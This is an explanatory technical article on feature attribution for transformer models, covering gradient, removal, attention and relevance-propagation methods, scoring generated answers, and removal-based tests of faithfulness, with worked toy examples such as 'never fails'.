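# Feature attribution for transformers: scoring groups of tokens and image regions, testing faithfulness, and why methods disagree

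## What does an attribution score claim about a model?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. Each technique takes one input, such as a film review or a photograph, and gives every part of it a score for how much that part mattered to the output. People usually view the scores as a saliency map, with some words of the review shaded or a heat map laid over the photograph. Much current work concerns the transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models and many image models.

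### From words and pixels to a logit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. To apply a transformer to images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut a picture into square patches and treated each patch like a word. A picture of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 512-by-512 picture with 16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 1,024 patches. Their model adds a learned position vector to each patch and puts one extra learned vector at the front of the sequence. It makes its prediction from the final state of that extra vector.

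The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. At a given position, an attention head computes a weight for each position (in a GPT-style model, only the current and earlier ones), forms a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors there, and adds the result to the current position's vector. The feed-forward network works on each position separately and also adds its output. The vector at each position is therefore a running total of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function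 converts the logits into probabilities. An image classifier instead produces one logit per class.

The residual stream is a sum, so a logit can be split into separate terms. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it as one term per attention head, one per feed-forward block and one for the embedding of the last token, leaving aside the final normalisation step. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) starts from the same property. These terms belong to components of the model. After the first attention layer, the vector at a position may already mix information from several tokens, and only the term for the last token's embedding belongs to a single input token. Attributing the logit to words or image patches therefore requires further assumptions.

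### Removing part of the input

Here, a feature is the smallest part of the input that receives a score, usually a token or a patch. A group is a set of features scored together, such as a phrase, a sentence or an image region. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show why groups are useful with the example of a bicycle in a picture. The bicycle is still recognisable after any one pixel is removed, but much harder to recognise after all the pixels of a wheel are removed.

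Many attribution methods need to represent a feature as absent, but a transformer has no natural setting for "absent". Researchers therefore mask the feature by replacing it with a stand-in, such as a mask token or a grey patch, or by blocking attention to it. The reference input that stands for "feature absent" is called the baseline. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing methods that simulate feature removal. They differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they condense the results into a score. To remove a feature, some methods substitute a neutral value, some average over values drawn from a data distribution, and some train a separate model for each subset of features.

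These methods share a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are kept. When S contains every feature, v(S) is the ordinary output. An input with n features has 2ⁿ possible sets S, so a six-word sentence with one feature per word has 64. The output must be a single number, such as the logit of the positive class for a classifier of film reviews. Generated text must first be converted to a number. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring how probable the model's original answer remains when parts of the input are masked.

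A score's meaning depends partly on the choice of stand-in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, and two standard methods give each input a score of 1/2. Against the baseline (1, 0), the first input never changes, so one of those methods gives it 0 and the second input 1. Neither pair of scores is a mistake, even though the model, input and output are the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. In text, deleting a word, masking it and replacing it with a bland synonym define three different value functions, so scores computed from them can differ without any error.

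### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, notes that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. That is unfortunate, because a score can make at least three different claims:

- **Local sensitivity**: how fast the output would change if the feature changed by a tiny amount. This is what a gradient measures.
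- **Contribution**: the feature's share of the output, or of the difference between the output and the baseline output. The shares of all features should add up to the whole.
- **Removal effect**: what the output loses when the feature goes and everything else stays, which is v(all features) minus v(all features except this one).

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an example to separate the first two. Suppose a model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second only $10,000.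 Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses the ranking by sensitivity, and both rankings are correct. The paper calls sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, which can be confusing because "local explanation" elsewhere means the explanation of a single prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) draws the same distinction and recommends comparing the two kinds of score separately.

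In a linear model with a zero baseline, contribution and removal effect are equal. Sensitivity can differ from both, and the difference can be much larger in a nonlinear model. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the function's only input gets a sensitivity score of zero, even though setting that input to zero would reduce the output to 0. Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, known as saturation, among the established weaknesses of plain gradient scores.

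Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, for piecewise-linear models, no saliency map can in general satisfy both ideas at once. The first idea requires that, within any region where the model is linear, the map depend only on the parameters that apply there and not on where in the region the input lies. The second requires that the output be recoverable from the map and the input. The two conflict because a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, while a map over the input has only D numbers. Their remedy also scores the network's internal constants, so the full explanation is no longer a map over the input alone. Transformers are not piecewise linear, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but the conflict is unlikely to vanish in a more complicated function.

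The removal effect is the easiest of the three claims to check, because anyone who can run the model can measure it. Covert and colleagues connect it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for a single circumstance. But the measured effect holds only with the rest of the input in place. When two words in a review carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, though removing both would. Ferrando and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they write that a token has no influence if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged. The amount removed also affects the result. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of different sizes over one photograph, the resulting maps centred on the main subject only when the squares were large.

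All three claims are about the model, not the world the data came from. If masking a postcode lowers a credit score, the model uses the postcode. Whether moving house would change anyone's ability to repay is a separate causal question, and Sarpong and Commey consider confusing the two a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses.

### The "never fails" example

Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what single-word scores can miss. When they mask "never", the model's prediction changes from positive to negative. They also report that methods that assign one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", though each word sounds negative on its own.

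The values below show how this can happen when the other four words stay in place and only these two are added or removed. The values are invented for illustration, and positive numbers stand for a favourable review.

| Kept alongside "Her acting … to impress" | v |
|---|---|
| neither word | 0 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −1 |
| both words | +1 |

Adding just "never" or just "fails" when neither word is present lowers the score from 0 to −1. Removing either word from the full sentence lowers the score from +1 to −1, a loss of 2. Removing both lowers it from +1 to 0, a loss of 1. Removing both words therefore lowers the score less than removing one, and the losses from removing each word separately add up to 4, compared with 1 for removing them together.

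Three different scores for "never" can be correctly calculated from the same four numbers. Its removal effect is +2. Adding it to the stripped-down sentence gives a score of −1. If the two words must share the total of +1, an even-handed rule gives each +1/2, since the table treats them identically. The table doesn't include the local sensitivity, because that concerns a tiny shift in the embedding of "never", and a slightly shifted embedding is generally not the embedding of any word.

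A score of +1 for the phrase "never fails" usefully shows that the words together make a compliment, but it omits the fact that either word alone would have counted against the film.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two qualities that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people; for an attribution, that means how well it matches what a person would have highlighted. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They warn that if a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation gives the judge a false reason to trust it.

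An attribution map can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

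In their view, human judgement therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to train or test against. Labels giving the correct answer to the task do not help, because an attribution should be just as accurate when the model is wrong.

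In an open model, we can inspect every weight and intermediate value, but the computation involves an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Any rule that reduces them to one number per word is itself an attribution method and needs the same scrutiny as the rest. We can also ask a language model to explain itself, but Kang and colleagues point out that its explanations have the same limitations as its other output. A strange-looking attribution map doesn't prove much either, because, as Ancona and colleagues note, it is hard to tell an error of the model from an error of the method.

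Jacovi and Goldberg go further and ask what a model's "reasoning process" means. They find no standard definition, only assumptions that researchers build into their tests. Heat maps rely on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and "never fails" is a counterexample because "never" is worth −1 without "fails" and +2 with it. They also think it is unproductive to keep showing that methods are not perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a particular kind of input.

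Anyone who wants to rely on attribution scores has to decide whether to score tokens, phrases, or sets of features that act together. They also need a way to test the scores without known correct scores to compare them with. When two methods highlight different words for the same output, they have to work out whether one method is wrong about the model or the two measure different things.

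## How are single tokens and image patches scored?

Methods for scoring single tokens and patches fall into four main families. Gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to the input. Removal methods mask features and rerun the model. Attention methods use the weights by which the model moves information between positions. Relevance propagation works backwards through the layers, dividing the output among the inputs. Depending on the method, scoring takes anywhere from a single run of the model to one run for every possible subset of features.

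### Gradients

Tokens are discrete, so gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to each token's embedding. This gives hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, one for each embedding coordinate, which must then be combined into a single score. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) squares the numbers and adds them up. The result is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raised or lowered the output. Adding the numbers without squaring them keeps the sign, but positive and negative values can cancel out.

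The plain gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures local sensitivity. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, however long the input is. Multiplying the gradient by the input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, takes the same two passes and is meant to estimate contribution. The estimate is accurate if the slope stays constant between the actual input and zero. Both scores are zero on the flat part of the function described earlier, which rises to 1 and then stays flat, because the slope there is zero.

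Integrated gradients averages the slope over a whole path. It starts at a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the input x, and computes

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Take the same function at an input of 2, with a baseline of 0. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to 1/2. Multiplied by the distance of 2, this gives a score of 1, the whole output. By the chain rule, the scores of all coordinates always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. (Squaring the coordinates, as Zhang and colleagues also do for integrated gradients, destroys it.)

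Software approximates the integral with a sum over K points on the path, which takes K forward and K backward passes. Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 as the typical range for K. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, take 20 steps, starting from the embedding of the end-of-text token. Sarpong and Commey also point out that the endpoints determine only the total attribution, and that its division among features depends on the path. This is awkward for text because the points between the endpoints generally correspond to no text, and training does little to constrain how the model behaves there.

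### Removing features

Leave-one-out scores each feature by its removal effect, f(x) − f(x without i). It takes one run per feature plus one for the original input, and works on any model whose output score or probability is available. In the "never fails" table, it gives each word +2. Some variants try to avoid the odd inputs that masking creates. For example, ReAGent, one of the methods in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), replaces each token with plausible alternatives and measures the change in the output.

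LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, fits a surrogate: a simple function that imitates the model around one input. It masks many random sets of features, records the outputs and fits

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i stays and 0 if it goes. The coefficients φ₁ to φₙ are the scores. Masked copies that are closer to the original count for more in the fit.

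For the two words in the table, the four outputs are 0, −1, −1 and +1. If all four get equal weight, the best fit gives each word +0.5, but each of its predictions is off by 0.75. For the full sentence, it predicts +0.25 instead of +1. If the version without either word gets almost no weight, both coefficients rise towards +2, the leave-one-out score. The user chooses the weighting, so LIME can give each word a score anywhere between +0.5 and +2 here for the same model.

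The Shapley value removes that particular choice. It imagines adding the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)]

The two words can be added in two orders. If "never" comes first, it lowers the output from 0 to −1, and "fails" then raises it by 2, to +1. If "fails" comes first, the effects are swapped. Each word's score is the average of its two effects, (−1 + 2)/2 = +0.5, and the two scores add up to the total of +1. Both scores are positive even though each word alone lowers the output, and neither word changes the output by +0.5 in either order.

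Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only scoring rule that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, features that never change the output get zero, and the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores. The proof takes the value function as given, so it doesn't determine how to mask a word. Shapley values give equal weight to every order in which features can be added, whereas Owen values, which Partition SHAP uses, include only orders that keep the members of a group together.

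An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets. For 20 tokens that is already 1,048,576 runs. One cheaper approach samples random orders. Another is KernelSHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), which fits the same linear surrogate as LIME but gives each masked copy the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where k is the number of features kept and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. In a six-word sentence, a copy that keeps one word or five gets a weight of 1/6, and a copy that keeps three gets 1/36. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and the empty input, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on those two. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit over all possible masks returns exactly the Shapley values. In practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of masks, and its scores are estimates.

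Sarpong and Commey explain that integrated gradients equals the Aumann–Shapley value. This value extends the Shapley value to continuous quantities, with all features added simultaneously in small increments instead of one by one.

### Attention weights

Attention weights need no computation beyond the forward pass. A typical map takes the weights at the position that makes the prediction, averages them over heads, and displays them over the words or patches. Researchers dispute whether such weights explain a prediction at all. One clear limitation, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP*, is that the weights are the same whichever class we ask about, so a picture with a cat and a dog gets one map for both.

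Weights in later layers also refer to vectors that already mix several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout (2020) tries to trace them back to the input by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write the step as

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ · Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

where A⁽ˡ⁾ is the attention matrix of layer l and the product starts from the identity matrix. Suppose a two-token text passes through two layers, and the first token can attend only to itself. In the first layer, the second token gives weight 0.4 to the first token and 0.6 to itself. In the second layer, it gives 0.5 to each. The last layer's weights alone suggest an even split. Rollout gives the first token 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and the second 0.3, because half of what the second position contributes had partly come from the first. Implementations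 usually mix each matrix with the identity matrix first, to allow for the vector that each position carries forward unchanged.

Rollout still uses only the attention weights. You et al. object that it ignores the feed-forward networks and the value vectors, which are the transformed token representations that attention adds up. If a token's value vector is close to zero, the token adds almost nothing to the attention output, even when its weight is large.

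Chefer, Gur and Wolf made rollout depend on the class in 2021. Their first method weighted each attention matrix by gradients and by a form of the relevance scores described below. A second paper the same year dropped the relevance scores. Its method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and then combines the layers by matrix multiplication. It needs one forward and one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues note that the result can only be positive, so the map leaves out evidence against the predicted class.

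### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. Its central principle is conservation: the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the output. In a linear layer, where neuron j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢWᵢⱼ, each input receives a share in proportion to what it put in:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢWᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ

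The small number ε prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron whose relevance is 8, they receive relevance of 6 and 2. An activation function with a single input passes all its relevance to that input.

Transformers contain operations that these rules do not cover. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al., 2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable explanations.

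Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector and divides it by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector barely changes the result. If we approximate this operation by a straight line at the actual input, the line's constant term accounts for almost all of the output. It absorbs a share of the relevance equal to Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the vector's variance and ε is a small stabilising number. With a variance of 1 and the common choice of ε = 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance reaches the inputs. Ali and colleagues solved this by treating the divisor as a fixed number, so the relevance passes through unchanged. AttnLRP keeps this rule, which Achtibat and colleagues derive from an approximation around zero instead of around the actual input.

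Softmax raises a different problem, because it returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. Part of its output is thus due to no input at all. Ali and colleagues' method, known as CP-LRP, avoids the problem by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all relevance through the value vectors. This conserves relevance but gives no credit to the computation that decided where to attend. AttnLRP does propagate through softmax, using the rule

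Rᵢ = xᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where s stands for the softmax outputs and R′ for the relevance that arrives at them. For inputs of 1 and 0, the outputs are about 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first output, 0.27 continues to the first input and a constant term absorbs the other 0.73. Achtibat and colleagues count absorbed relevance as preserved, but it never reaches a token, so the token scores need not add up to the logit. They report that earlier variants, which forced softmax to conserve relevance strictly, were numerically unstable.

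AttnLRP also needs a rule for dividing relevance between attention weights and the value vectors they multiply. It gives half to each, as the Shapley value does for a product of two numbers with a zero baseline.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the families on an image classifier (ViT-B-16) and on LLaMa 2-7b, which classified film reviews and predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. They replaced tokens or image regions in order of score, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better.

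| Method | Passes per explained output | Images | Film reviews | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | K forward, K backward | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
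| KernelSHAP | 1 forward per sampled mask | 4.71 | not run | not run |
| CP-LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | 1 forward, 1 backward | 6.06 | not run | not run |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

In a test by AttnLRP's developers, AttnLRP came first on every task. Rollout did worse than random scores on both text tasks. KernelSHAP did well on images, but the developers considered that it required too much computation for the language models. On images, most of AttnLRP's gain comes from the γ-rule, which amplifies positive contributions in linear layers to suppress noise, and little comes from its rules for attention. Adding the γ-rule to CP-LRP raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP, which also uses the γ-rule on images, scored only 0.13 higher. On text, where neither method used the γ-rule, AttnLRP's advantage over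 CP-LRP was much larger.

You et al. found a flaw in how AttnLRP handles products. Consider f = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives an output of 24. If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, AttnLRP assigns half of the 24 to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others, for scores of 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The two networks have identical outputs and gradients for every input, so the difference comes only from the placement of the brackets. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both networks, and the Shapley value with a zero baseline gives 8 to each.

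They also fine-tuned BERT, an older text model, on two sets of film reviews and checked how closely each method matched leave-one-out. CP-LRP matched it better than AttnLRP, even though AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete features in order of score. Treating attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers. Leave-one-out can miss redundant words, so matching it more closely does not make CP-LRP the more faithful method overall.

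In comparisons, "LRP" can also refer to quite different procedures. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers applied the rules only inside attention blocks and skipped redistribution through feed-forward blocks.

### Heat maps for vision transformers

All these methods apply to image patches, but Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, designed one specifically for vision transformers. Chefer and colleagues multiply attention weights by their gradients. LeGrad uses the gradients alone. At each layer l, it averages the vectors at all positions and applies the model's final classifier to the average, which gives an intermediate score sˡ for the chosen class. It then differentiates that score with respect to the layer's attention weights and computes

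Êˡ = average over heads and attending positions of max(0, ∂sˡ/∂Aˡ)

The result has one number for each position that receives attention. LeGrad drops the entry for the extra vector at the front of the sequence, averages the maps of all layers, arranges the numbers as an image and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Because of this rescaling, the numbers can be used to rank patches within one image, but they cannot add up to a logit.

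LeGrad also works on CLIP-type models, which score how well an image matches a text. It then explains the score for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Raw attention in these models is often high at a few spots in the background, and methods that multiply by attention highlight them too. The gradients there tend to be small, so those spots mostly don't appear in LeGrad's maps.

Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. On ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, they scored each map by dividing the area it shared with the object by the total area the two covered. LeGrad scored 58.7%, compared with 47.5% for Chefer and colleagues' second method and 40.6% for rollout. On the more varied OpenImages collection, the corresponding score was 48.4% for LeGrad and 9.4% for the next best method, TextSpan.

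These results only measure plausibility, since a model may rely on the background. When the team instead covered image regions in order of score, LeGrad's lead over TextSpan almost disappeared. Covering the highest-scored regions first gave an average accuracy of 15.06% for LeGrad and 15.10% for TextSpan, where lower is better. On the largest model, TextSpan did slightly better when the lowest-scored regions were covered first. LeGrad processes 96 images per second, compared with 3.8 for TextSpan and 21 for Chefer and colleagues' method.

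### Scoring a generated answer

A language model predicts each token of its answer separately, based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, scores the prompt separately for each output token of interest and adds up the scores. It discards the scores on earlier generated tokens, so it misses any influence the prompt has through those tokens.

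Suppose a model reads two sentences, P1 and P2, writes an intermediate step G and then writes an answer. P1 has 90% of the influence on G and P2 has 10%, while G has 80% of the influence on the answer and P2 has 20%. Row attribution credits P2 with 0.2 and P1 with nothing, even though P1 strongly influences the answer through G. Including the influence that passes through G gives P1 a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and P2 a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

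CAGE, which Walker and Ewetz introduced in December 2025, carries out this calculation for whole answers. It applies an existing attribution method at every generation step, sets negative scores to zero and rescales each step's scores to add up to 1. The results form a matrix A of direct influences. The total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. The term A covers direct influence, A² covers paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The series ends because influence only runs forward in time. To explain a chosen part of the answer, CAGE adds the rows of Y that belong to it and reports the columns for the prompt.

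Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 models (4 and 8 billion). They scored whole sentences to save computation, and combined CAGE with five underlying methods, including integrated gradients, ReAGent and simple sentence removal. There were three tasks:

- **Facts**: the model repeats some of the claims in its prompt.
- **Math**: it solves short word problems padded with irrelevant sentences.
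- **MorehopQA**: it answers questions that require several steps of reasoning over a long text.

In tests that deleted prompt sentences in order of score, CAGE outperformed row attribution in all 80 reported comparisons. The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts, and 16% on Math. The paper's headline figure of 40% comes from another measure, available only for Math, which is the fraction of the original problem's sentences whose scores lie within 50% of an equal share. CAGE did better on this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons. For sentence removal on the smaller Llama model, it raised the fraction from 0.24 to 0.42, but for integrated gradients on the larger one, the fraction fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151. The measure assumes that the model should rely about equally on every relevant sentence, but a model can solve a problem correctly without doing so.

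Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it cannot show that a prompt sentence made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping negative scores, or dropping the rescaling, made the results substantially worse. The rescaling attributes each step entirely to the preceding text, so even a step that the model produced largely from knowledge in its weights passes a full unit of credit back to the prompt. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not as a description of the model's internal computation. When only the final answer needs explaining, CAGE takes more computation than row attribution because it must also score the intermediate steps.

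CAGE's graph can only be as good as the scores that go into it, and several 2026 papers try to improve those scores for decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, as GPT does. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces new faithfulness metrics and Grad-ELLM, a method that uses gradients to weight the channels of the model's internal vectors and attention to weight the tokens. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that linear approximations miss too much of how such models generate text. They combine second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, with a measure of token-to-token influence across layers and the change in the model's predictions when a token is masked. They report better faithfulness than existing methods across several models, and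 closer agreement with human annotations.

*DMDIntel* (2026) scores tokens using dynamic mode decomposition, a technique for fitting a linear system to a sequence of states. In its own tests, masking the top-scored tokens caused the largest or second-largest drop in accuracy and confidence for every model and dataset. Integrated gradients also produced large drops in accuracy on HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts, but often by selecting a few explicitly toxic words. *DMDIntel* counts this as a failure to find the words that supply context. But if masking a few slurs is enough to change the classification, the short list may accurately show what the classifier used.

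## How is faithfulness tested by removing input?

Attributions have no known correct answers to check against, so most tests of faithfulness use the model itself. They remove parts of the input in order of their scores and measure how the output changes. Masking the top-scored words should degrade the output more than masking random words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, call scores faithful only if they pass this comparison.

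### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests for image classifiers. Deletion removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and plots the probability of the predicted class along the way. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order. With a good attribution, the deletion curve falls quickly and has a small area under it, while the insertion curve rises quickly and has a large one. If N is the set of all n features and Tₖ contains the k highest-scored ones, the areas are

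deletion = (1/n) Σₖ v(N without Tₖ)

insertion = (1/n) Σₖ v(Tₖ)

with k running from 1 to n.

Tests on text more often use a pair of measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. These apply to a rationale R, which is a passage picked out as the reason for a prediction:

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without R)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R)

Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence without the rationale. Sufficiency is low if the rationale alone nearly restores the original output, so, confusingly, lower sufficiency is better. When a method scores every token instead of picking a passage, researchers average the drop over a series of removals. The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

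AOPC = (1/n) Σₖ [v(N) − v(N without the first k features in the removal order)]

Comprehensiveness removes the highest-scoring parts of the input first, and sufficiency removes the lowest-scoring parts first. This form of comprehensiveness equals v(N) minus the deletion area, so it measures the same thing as the deletion test.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use two models that are small enough to check by hand:

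f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four features equal 1, both models output 1. Both are linear, so with a baseline of zero the correct scores are simply the weights. Removing features one at a time gives these outputs:

| Model and order | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, highest first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 |
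| f₁, lowest first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| f₂, highest first | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| f₂, lowest first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |

The deletion area for f₁ is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.25. Both attributions are exactly right, but the one for f₂ scores better on both measures because f₂ depends mostly on one feature.

### Predicting the output for random masks

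Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. A stricter test uses the scores as a linear surrogate g, of the kind LIME fits, to predict the output for any mask. We then draw random masks, run the model on each and compute

R² = 1 − Σ(v(S) − g(S))² / Σ(v(S) − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average output over the masks. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always guessing the average. Negative values are worse than that guess.

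The invented "never fails" values show how much the results depend on the masks. The equally weighted LIME fit misses each of the four outputs by 0.75 and has an R² of 0.18. Leave-one-out does much worse. If the constant is set to match the output for the full sentence, its scores of +2 per word predict −3 when both words are removed. The true value is 0, and R² falls to −2.27.

The result reverses if we only use masks that remove at most one word. Leave-one-out predicts all three outputs with an R² of 1, while the same LIME fit gets 0.37. R² under uniform masks therefore favours methods fitted to uniform masks. Testing on fresh masks guards against memorising the masks used for fitting, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

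Uniform masks also rarely test small changes to a long text. With 100 tokens, each kept with probability 1/2, nearly every mask keeps between 35 and 65. R² then measures how well the scores predict the output when about half the tokens are missing, whereas a removal effect concerns text with one token missing. Reporting R² at several retention rates would show this difference but would no longer give a single ranking. A low R² does not necessarily mean that the scores were badly chosen. For the four "never fails" values, no surrogate that adds up one score per word can achieve an R² above 0.18.

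### Masked inputs are unlike training data

All these tests use inputs that were rare or absent in the model's training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because it lacks information. A mask can even add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the first pixels added to a plain canvas form an oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore insert pixels into a blurred image. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant grey, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

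Language models have a similar problem. Madsen and colleagues point out that pre-training for models such as BERT masks only about 12 to 15% of tokens, whereas a deletion curve runs to 100%. When they gave fully masked texts to ordinary fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, the models did worse than always guessing the most common class. They should have done about as well, since the only information left was the length of the text.

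Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. It masks the top-scored features in every example, trains a new model on the masked data, and measures how far accuracy falls. Masks are then a normal part of the model's training data, but each combination of method, masking level and random seed needs its own training run. Testing nine methods at ten levels with five seeds would take 450 runs.

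The retrained model also differs from the model being explained. It can learn to use a redundant word that the original ignored, so accuracy may stay high even though the attribution was right for the original. The masks can also leak the label. If a method always highlights the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, the position of the gap after removal reveals the class, and the new model can classify every review from that position alone. Madsen and colleagues had earlier developed a version of ROAR that recalculates the scores after each removal. They say it solves the redundancy problem, but it still requires retraining and leaks labels.

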